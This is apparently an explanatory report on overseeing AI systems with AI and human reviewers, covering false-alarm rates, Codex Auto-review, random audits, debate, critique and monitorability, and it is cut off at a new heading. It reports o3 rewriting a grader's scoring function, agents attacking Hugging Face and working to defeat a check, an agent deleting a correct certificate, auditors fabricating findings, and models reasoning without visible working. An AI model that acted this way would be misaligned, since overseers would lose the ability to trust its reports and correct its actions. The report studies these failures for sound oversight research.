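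Studies of scientific peer review suggest that the overlap between AI and human reviewers' criticisms is fairly small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from AI agents. The scientists judged 60.0% of the points made by an agent running GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. However, the agents could make at most five points per paper. The best human reviewers, who had no such limit, made about twice as many good points in total.

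Kim and colleagues then measured how much the AI and human reviews overlapped. If one reviewer says that a graph has no error bars and another says that its colours are hard to read, their criticisms have the same target but are different. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the human reviewers' targets but only 46% of their criticisms. A journal that switched to AI reviewers would therefore lose about half of the criticisms its human reviewers would have given authors.

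Human reviewers also find different faults from one another. One AI reviewer made 27.1% of the criticisms in a given human review, while a second human reviewer made 25.8%. By that measure, an AI can replace one human reviewer about as well as another person can. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

The kind of problem an AI reviewer misses may matter more than the number it misses. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human reviewers raised about nine concerns per paper about the work as a whole, such as whether it was new or worth doing, that no AI system flagged. The AI systems raised more comments overall, often about specific technical problems. An editor who relied only on them might get a thorough list of errors but not learn that the paper wasn't worth publishing.

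Code review shows a similar pattern. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT to review 179 proposed changes that people had already reviewed. It suggested only 10% of the improvements that the human reviewers had suggested. It also raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports the lowest overlap between human and AI reviews. It covers instruction files, which are plain-text files that tell a coding agent how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. No automated test can show whether such a rule is sensible. The researchers collected 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised about changes to these files, then had three AI products review the same changes with access to the whole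 project. Each product raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they raised only 6.9%. The files' authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products missed.

A lack of judgement can't fully explain why AI review products miss concerns that people raise. Yang and colleagues argue that AI reviewers are blind to questions of judgement, such as whether a rule should exist at all, and the products did raise only one of 146 concerns about rules that added nothing useful. But they also did badly on matters they could have checked. They raised none of the 38 concerns that people had raised about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project, and their best score on commands and links that wouldn't work was 7%.

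This may be partly because the products weren't engaging with the files. About a third of the reviews by OpenAI's Codex were under 600 characters and ignored the instructions altogether. The test also gave no credit for valid points that people hadn't made, and no second person took it for comparison. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a second person might have repeated about a quarter of the concerns, which is still far more than 3.9%, though reviewing papers is a different task.

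Yang and colleagues also looked at 139 real-world changes with AI-written instruction files that both a person and an AI had reviewed. In 109 of them, the person caught at least one real problem that the AI had missed. The study doesn't report how often the AI caught a problem that the person had missed.

### Which tasks support substitution

The case for replacing people is strongest when a fault is easy to recognise once someone looks, but people have too many items to check. Approval prompts for clearly dangerous commands are an example. The classifier caught far more of these commands than the testers did, including almost all of those the testers caught. A company would probably lose very little by replacing these prompts with a good classifier. The fraud study also supports replacing untrained advisers in textbook cases, although it didn't measure whether people and models failed on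 the same proposals.

An AI may catch as many violations as trained people who apply a written policy carefully, but raise more false alarms. Whether it can replace them then depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Keeping an advertisement off an acceptable video does little harm, while wrongly removing someone's post or closing their account can do real harm. The best evidence on this question is also the oldest, so a company would need to repeat the comparison with a current model and its own cases.

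The case for replacing human reviewers is weakest in open-ended review, where reviewers must also decide what counts as a problem. An AI reviewer can match or beat a person on the quality of individual criticisms and still leave out much of what that person would have said. It can add new points to a human review, but using it instead of people loses some of theirs, including doubts about whether the work should be done at all.

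A single product can involve both kinds of task. In the shop's case, an AI overseer is well suited to checking whether a refund falls within the deadline, but not to deciding whether to make an exception for a loyal customer. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude Code. Auto mode is now the default, but the company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run their live services.

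## Scaling with volume, cost and false alarms

An AI overseer can be useful even if it judges worse than a person, because there may be no person free to judge. The usual argument for AI oversight at scale goes like this:

1. The output of AI systems is growing faster than the number of people who can review it.
2. AI checks are cheap and fast.
3. Therefore, AI checks can cover everything.

Software companies provide good evidence for the first premise. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year. Review became a bottleneck, and only 16% of proposed changes received substantive comments.

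The second premise is true of only some checks, but the weakest part of the argument is the step to the conclusion. An overseer can read every item, but somebody still has to deal with the ones it flags. If people do this, their workload keeps growing with the volume of output. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the overseer raises few enough false alarms for the available people to handle, which is often untrue when bad items are rare.

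### What AI checks cost

Simple checks are cheap. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* lists prices for checking an agent's actions that range from about 4 cents for a pair of cheap models to 89 cents for a panel of three expensive ones. A million checks would cost about $44,000 with the pair and $890,000 with the panel, compared with $2.5 million for a person who earned $30 an hour and spent five minutes on each. In the study of video moderation, one of the two best models cost about a thirty-fifth as much as people.

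Thorough checks cost much more. Anthropic's Code Review uses a team of agents to look for bugs in each proposed change, then verify what they find to filter out false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so reviewing a million changes would cost $15 million to $25 million. With Code Review, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. People still decide whether to approve each change.

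Much of the money spent on extra computing may go towards avoiding false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computing their code reviewer could use, a small amount was enough to find a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. More computing mostly made the reviewer better calibrated and reduced its false alarms. A cheaper check may therefore find many of the faults but leave people with more false alarms to sort through.

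Checking less often can also reduce false alarms. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared an AI auditor that always ran with one that ran only when rules triggered it. The selective version used 14,600 tokens per run instead of 47,800. It detected 72.8% of unsafe runs, down from 81.5%, but its false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 5.9%. The researchers had also tuned the auditor's instructions, so the triggers may not explain all of the improvement.

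### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Auto-review uses automated checks to reduce the number of decisions that people have to make. Codex, the company's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a website. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve the action based on the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effects.

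Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times instead of 3. The exact ratio depends on the kind of work and how the user sets up the sandbox.

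Auto-review read only 7.2% of the actions, because the sandbox limited the harm that the others could do. It gave Codex a reason for each denial, and Codex usually found another way to continue. A false alarm would therefore often use some computing time but not need a person's attention.

Real traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions to measure detection well, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic tests. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as transferring data or weakening security in ways the user hadn't intended. It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from malicious instructions planted in material the agent had read. That rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. On the hard version of another test, MonitoringBench, auto-review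 caught 96.1% of cases, which means it rejected at least one action in the run.

Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. If users were right to approve all of them, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. The true rate could be a little lower, because users sometimes approve dangerous actions without reading them.

OpenAI warns against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system ever to be completely reliable. Auto-review also doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

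### When false alarms outnumber catches

Suppose an overseer checks *N* items. With base rate *r*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, it catches *Nrd* bad items and wrongly flags *N*(1 − *r*)*f* acceptable ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

catches / false alarms = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [*d* / *f*]

The *N* cancels out, so checking more items doesn't change this ratio or the precision that follows from it. The first bracket depends only on how common bad items are, and the second only on the overseer. An overseer that detects 80% of bad items and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones has a *d*/*f* of 16. That may sound good, but if only one item in 1,000 is bad, there are 999 acceptable items for every bad one, so false alarms outnumber catches by about 62 to 1. Here are the results for 1,000,000 items, with the same overseer at two base rates:

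| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Catches | 800 | 80,000 |
| Misses | 200 | 20,000 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 45,000 |
| Total flags | 50,750 | 125,000 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 64% |

At the lower base rate, even catching all 1,000 bad items would raise the overseer's precision to only about 2%. For half of its flags to be correct at 80% detection, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%.

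The overseer still saves a lot of work. At five minutes per item, one person would need about 46 years of full-time work to read a million items, but a little over two years to read only the flags. However, the number of flags grows in proportion to the number of items. If output tripled every year, as code output per engineer did at Anthropic, then after three years the overseer would raise about 1.4 million flags, more than the original number of items. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI overseers, warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who handle them.

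People may also review the flags badly, because they miss more targets when targets are rare. The overseer has made bad items 16 times as common in the reviewer's pile, but with a precision of 1.6%, the reviewer still has to open about 63 flags to find one.

For agents, the false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. Suppose an overseer wrongly flags 1% of acceptable actions and a harmless session contains 50 of them. If the false alarms are independent, about 39% of harmless sessions will include at least one.

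The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare its target is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour from the early part of an agent's run, avoids this by calculating precision at a base rate of 8%. No model it tested had both high enough precision and few enough misses for reliable use. The 8% figure is a stand-in based on how often users make malicious requests, and AI systems may misbehave much less often.

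Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to estimate base rates in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success. In sessions from the research organisation Transluce, where Zhang works, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. An overseer with 80% detection and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 24% at a base rate of 1.9%, but 1.6% at 0.1%. A company therefore can't assume that an overseer will be as precise on its own data as on somebody else's.

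### Measuring how common a fault is

Researchers can measure error rates only if they know which items are bad. For agents, one of the main sources of such labelled data is METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these and found problem behaviour in 1,676. The two kinds that matter most here are reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

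Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer models. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve programming problems. It found that its code shared a library with the grader, and changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. Every auditor recognised this as reward hacking.

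These results may not carry over to ordinary use. About 62% of the records that people reviewed contained problem behaviour. METR warns that this share isn't a meaningful base rate, since it depends on which records the researchers chose to review. With so many problem records, even an auditor with a 5% false-positive rate would have very high precision. The sandbagging examples are also artificial, because METR found no natural cases of deliberate sandbagging. It instead instructed models to underperform, then removed mentions of the instruction from their reasoning. METR says these examples are often obvious.

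Hall and Thompson consider the models they tested as auditors extremely useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is, but impractical for catching nearly every case. The harder they tried to catch every problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through.

Estimating how common a fault is can work despite many false alarms because errors can be subtracted from a total, even when nobody knows which flags are wrong. If *p* is the share of all items that the overseer flags, then

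estimated base rate = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example with a true base rate of 10%, the overseer flags 12.5% of items. The estimate is (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%, which matches the true rate even though more than a third of the flags are false.

However, this works poorly for rare faults unless the company knows the false-positive rate very precisely. Suppose the rate is 5.1%, but the company believes it is 5%. At a true base rate of 10%, the company would estimate about 10.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. At a true base rate of 0.1%, it would estimate about 0.23%, more than twice the correct figure. Hall and Thompson's optimism about estimating prevalence is therefore most convincing for common faults. This may be why Zhang took particular care to avoid false positives when identifying severe cases.

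People can get a good estimate of how often a common fault occurs without an AI overseer. If they read 1,000 random items and the base rate is 10%, the margin of error is about two percentage points. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same sample would contain one bad item on average, which is too few to measure the rate well. An AI overseer that reads everything is therefore most useful for rare faults, but its false alarms also distort the results most when faults are rare.

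### METR's AI-assisted investigation

People who rely on AI to read for them face other problems besides false alarms. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

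In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators did most of the reading with AI agents. This used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on analysing messages and running experiments. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. AI oversight made the investigation possible in the time available, but it was neither cheap nor easy to arrange.

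METR gives three warnings about its analysis agents:

- **Errors:** One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice, and they expect that other errors remain.
- **Bias:** The analysis agents would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent they were studying. One failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to look at the same case, it suggested that the first may have made the action sound too worrying.
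- **Deception:** The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

The investigators tried to check the analysis by hand. But the agents had written well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, and the original messages were difficult to understand out of context, so the investigators had to take a lot on trust. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation so quickly without AI.

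These difficulties arose because the agents' output was itself too long to review, not because of the base-rate problem. Relevant activity was common in the transcripts, since OpenAI had selected most of them because the agents had used the message board at the centre of the incident. A yes-or-no flag is relatively easy to check against the original item, but a long report adds to the amount of text that needs review.

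*How good are slop vestigators* suggests that the errors were not unique to METR's set-up. It tested AI agents on investigations of message boards and scored them mostly on how many of the important findings they covered. The best model averaged 51.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 48.6%.

### Checking at random

Overseers may not need to check everything if the aim is to discourage deliberate misconduct. Economists have long argued that inspections can be rare if penalties are large enough. If an agent gains *g* from breaking a rule, an audit happens with probability *q* and being caught costs *s*, then breaking the rule doesn't pay when

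*q* × *s* > *g*

With a 1% chance of an audit, the penalty for misconduct has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter it. A court often can't collect that much from a person, but an AI developer can choose the size of the penalty because it writes the agent's training objective.

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that rare audits can deter every type of agent in its model if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance when an audit will happen. If agents can erase the evidence, a developer has to make misconduct less rewarding or concealment harder. The Hugging Face incident shows why this matters, because the agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and many of them worked on ways to defeat it.

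Random audits don't remove the need to check for honest mistakes. The chance of getting caught doesn't deter the shop's assistant from accidentally misreading an order date. The customer who receives the resulting email benefits only if someone checks that email.

### Why OpenAI's code reviewer stays quiet

To decide when their reviewer should comment, Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

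*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F*

where *P* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the harm from a false alarm. A comment is worth making when this value is above zero, which means that

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that would save an hour if correct is worth making when it is at least 21% likely to be right. A comment on a minor matter of style that would save 6 minutes has to be about 94% likely to be right. If a comment would prevent a failure that takes 1,000 minutes to repair, a 1.5% chance is enough. A precision of 1.6% can therefore be acceptable when the faults are serious and people have time to check the comments.

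The formula treats each comment separately, but programmers' trust depends on all the comments they have seen. A reviewer that finds more bugs in testing may prevent fewer in practice if programmers learn to ignore it. This is why Trębacz and colleagues accepted a lower detection rate.

Within OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of the other comments may be correct but not worth acting on, so this isn't a direct measure of precision. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a revision. Because the reviewer deliberately leaves out doubtful findings, a review with no comments is weak evidence that the code is sound, and Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat one as a guarantee.

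Rewarding an overseer only for finding problems can train it to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded AI auditors for concerning findings, and the auditors learned to fabricate them. A reward based on comparing two investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include harmless systems in the training to keep false positives low.

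### When an agent acts on a false alarm

A false alarm that reaches a person wastes that person's time. If it goes straight to an agent with instructions to fix the problem, the agent may damage correct work.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how agents respond to false accusations. Each of their 365 tasks began with correct work that the agent had inherited or just completed. Then a message or file wrongly attributed a later problem to that work. The agent could find evidence supporting the work but could not get the facts that would have settled the question. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

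In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. No replacement was available, and removing the certificate would have cut off secure access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed it anyway, while three other models kept it and asked the certificate's provider to investigate. Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.06% of runs. Stronger models did less damage overall, but when they did, they had often already found evidence that the work was correct.

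The accusations came from sources such as colleagues, managers and project files, so the study doesn't directly measure how agents respond to an AI overseer. It also deliberately used claims that the agents couldn't check, whereas an agent can often test a reviewer's comment by running the code. Ordinary false alarms therefore probably cause damage less often. But when bad items are rare, even a low rate of damage would matter. In the example with a million items and a base rate of 0.1%, the overseer raises 49,950 false alarms and catches 800 bad items. If agents damaged correct work in response to 2% of the false alarms, they would spoil 999 items, more than the overseer caught.

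Simple safeguards reduced the damage. In tests with two of the models, agents without any safeguard damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. Mao and colleagues reduced this to 13.2% by telling agents not to undo verified work unless they had new, checkable evidence. A gate that blocked irreversible actions when an agent seemed to be giving in to an accusation reduced the rate to 10.8%, which is 74% lower than without any safeguard. The agent could get past the gate by citing evidence or asking a user to confirm the change, so a person would still have to deal with some of the false alarms.

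## Scaling with difficulty when the checked system is more capable

An overseer's detection rate and false-positive rate can get worse as the work gets harder, but they stay the same when there is only more of it. If the shop's assistant writes ten times as many refund emails, each email is as easy to judge as before, and the shop can run more copies of the overseer to keep up. But when the shop asks the assistant to draft contracts with suppliers, the overseer may not be able to tell a sound clause from a harmful one. Running more copies won't help if the model doesn't understand contracts.

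In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand. An AI overseer reads fast enough to keep up, so difficulty matters more than volume for it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for letting a weaker system oversee a stronger one starts from the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, while checking a finished grid takes a minute. Tallinn and Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* gives the example of a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from people's evaluations of its attempts, although people couldn't demonstrate the movement well. If the claim holds generally, an overseer can be less capable than the system it checks.

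The reason is clearest for a chain of deductions. As *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains, whoever produces the chain has to find a path to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that each link is valid. Computer scientists study a precise version of this difference, known as P versus NP, which is whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. Most of them think not, but nobody has proved it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates this computational gap from a factual one (picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it) and an aesthetic one (a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it).

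*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the claim on difficult mathematics. Three models checked the steps of their own solutions, and each agreed with human markers on a larger share of steps than it had got right. This shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving every step, since a model that got 60% of its steps right and marked every step correct would agree with the markers 60% of the time.

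How well the claim holds depends on the task. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a good checker: its approvals must match what is true, checking must take far fewer resources than producing an answer, and a system trained to win its approval must not be able to fool it systematically. According to the paper, such checkers exist today only in formal fields, where a computer can test a proof, run a program or apply the rules of a game.

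Checking a more capable system works best when its output is a proof written for a computer. Software tests each step against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether the author is a student or a system far more capable than any mathematician. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they intended, because the software will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. That takes some expertise, but usually much less than finding the proof.

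A long report with no answer key is harder to check. Suppose the shop asks an AI for 200 pages on whether to start selling in Germany. An overseer can compare each claim with its source, which is much easier than writing the report. But if the report never mentions German packaging law, checking its claims won't reveal the omission. The overseer has to think of packaging law independently, as the author should have done. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes the related point that checking takes little work only once there is a specification of a correct answer, and that a model good at checking answers isn't necessarily good at writing that specification.

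The claim is weakest for advice whose effects appear months later. Suppose the assistant tells the shop in September to order twice as much stock for Christmas. The overseer can check the arithmetic and the past sales figures, but to judge the advice it has to forecast demand, which is the task the assistant was given. The shop will know how much it sold by January, but it will already have paid for the stock. One good Christmas would also be weak evidence that the assistant forecasts well, since the weather or a competitor's closure could explain the sales.

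### Critique

Researchers have developed several methods to help a weaker judge with work it would struggle to assess alone. In one method, called critique, the overseen system gives an answer. A critic, which can be another copy of the same model, then points to specific faults, such as an input for which a program returns the wrong result. The judge checks whether those faults are real and decides whether to accept the answer. This helps because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it.

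By 2022, researchers had shown that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries, although the models also invented faults. They found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so a developer can't assume that critics will improve as fast as the work they check.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, responding to each other over several rounds. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so that the judge doesn't have to find them. Results up to 2024 were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped much less, or not at all, when the judge could see everything.

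*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge assessed solutions with only the proposer's argument, a setup called consultancy.

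The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that averages F1 for correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting a smaller share of incorrect solutions, which fell by 7.3 to 10 points. In one of these pairs, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%.

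In the other two pairs, the critic was barely better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying on a critic. A single critique gave most of the benefit of the full debate at a lower cost, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

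Debate helped AI judges less than human judges in Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Human judges chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. This improvement is statistically significant, but guessing at random would give 50%. Hearing from a single adviser didn't help the human judges.

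Results varied among AI judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The results may differ from Elasky and colleagues' partly because the tasks differ. A judge can check a critic's counterexample by tracing the program's steps, but it may have to judge an unfamiliar claim about technology solely by which argument sounds better.

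Researchers have also begun to use debate for training, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues used it to improve a model's accuracy in mathematics, but their debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

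### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, the weaker model labels a set of examples, such as whether each of 10,000 emails follows the refund rules. A developer then trains the strong model on those labels, mistakes included, and tests whether it becomes more accurate than the weak model. Burns and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that the strong model can become more accurate, but they had to stop training early to keep it from copying the weak model's errors.

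*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains mathematically why a strong model can outperform the weak model that labels its training data. Under the paper's assumptions, the strong model has already learned the relevant concept from its earlier training, and the weak labels draw it out. This suggests that random labeling mistakes matter less than systematic ones. If the weak model mislabels emails at random, the refund rule is still the best explanation of the labels. But if it always rejects refunds on gifts, the strong model may learn that gifts don't qualify.

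In experiments, researchers can tell these outcomes apart because they have the correct answers. A developer who used the method because nobody could judge the strong model's work wouldn't have those answers, and so couldn't tell which outcome had occurred. The method also produces a trained model rather than a judgment of any particular output, so it can't replace checking an email before it is sent.

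### How often oversight succeeds at a given skill gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which plays the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Models played each other in both roles, and the researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

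probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini rated 400 points higher leaves it with about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In their model of this relationship, skill at a game stays flat until a player is capable enough to understand the game, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between the two roles, so the same gap in general ability can matter far more in one game than in another.

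Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have an 80% chance of success would all succeed only about 51% of the time. The estimates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

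| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right 50% of the time. Debate's estimate at this gap is therefore almost no evidence that the judge's skill helps, even though it looks far better than the rest.

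The slopes are more encouraging because in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability improved Guards more than Houdinis. Oversight at a fixed gap should therefore become easier as both sides improve. Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, but more capable Houdinis won more often there because more of their flaws worked, not because they were better at hiding working flaws from the Guard.

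These percentages are a poor guide to how often a real overseer would succeed. The researchers told the models to misbehave, the games are much simpler than real work, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The models are also old, and the estimates for chains come from fitted lines rather than from running chains of overseers. The study gives better evidence that how often oversight succeeds depends on the task as well as the size of the capability gap.

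### Choosing a weaker or an equal overseer

A developer checking a capable system has to choose how capable the overseer should be. A weaker model costs less, and the developer may have more reason to trust it, but it may not understand the work. An equally capable model is more likely to understand the work, but it costs more and may make the same mistakes (the error correlation that Goel and colleagues studied). Developers often choose an equally capable model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another.

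Critique is a partial solution, since a strong critic can find the faults while a weaker judge decides whether they are real. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, this worked in some pairs even though the critic was the same model as the proposer, so the two copies can't have made all the same mistakes. But the judge must still be able to follow the criticism, and it may accept flawed work if the critic misses the fault.

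Another option is to give the weaker overseer more time and more to read. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor of a strong agent does better when it can use more computing power to think. The extra thinking helps even more when the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought, its written reasoning. In the paper, asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers also improved monitoring.

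### When there is less reasoning to read

This second option depends on the overseen system writing down how it reached its answer, and frontier models can increasingly reach answers without doing so. AISI tests models before release for monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), AISI's technical report on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

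One test required models to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. An overseer that sees only the answer to a 40-minute problem may have to solve the problem itself, which would make checking the answer no easier than producing it.

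The test measures what models can do without written reasoning, not how often they leave it out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

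When a model's reasoning becomes less visible, this matters least for work that an overseer can test directly. A computer can check a finished proof without a record of how the model found it. But for the stock order, the assistant's reasoning may be the only sign that it ignored last year's returns or confused two products.

### Use by frontier laboratories

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was "no documented case" of frontier AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. They use the definitions of scalable oversight from Amodei and colleagues and from Bowman and colleagues. They treat control techniques, which guard against a model that deliberately works against its overseers, separately and say developers already apply these to running agents.

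For debate and weak-to-strong training, the claim still appears to hold in early December 2026. The debate training described above was research, and no frontier laboratory seems to have publicly reported using either method to build or run a product, though one could be doing so without disclosing it.

Critique is harder to exclude because OpenAI's code reviewer, a live product, writes specific criticisms that programmers or agents then check. If this counts as a scalable oversight protocol, the claim is wrong. But OpenAI built the reviewer on the same underlying model as the code writer, so its widespread use is better evidence that AI can check a large volume of work than that a weaker model can oversee a stronger one.

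## Shared errors between the checker and the checked

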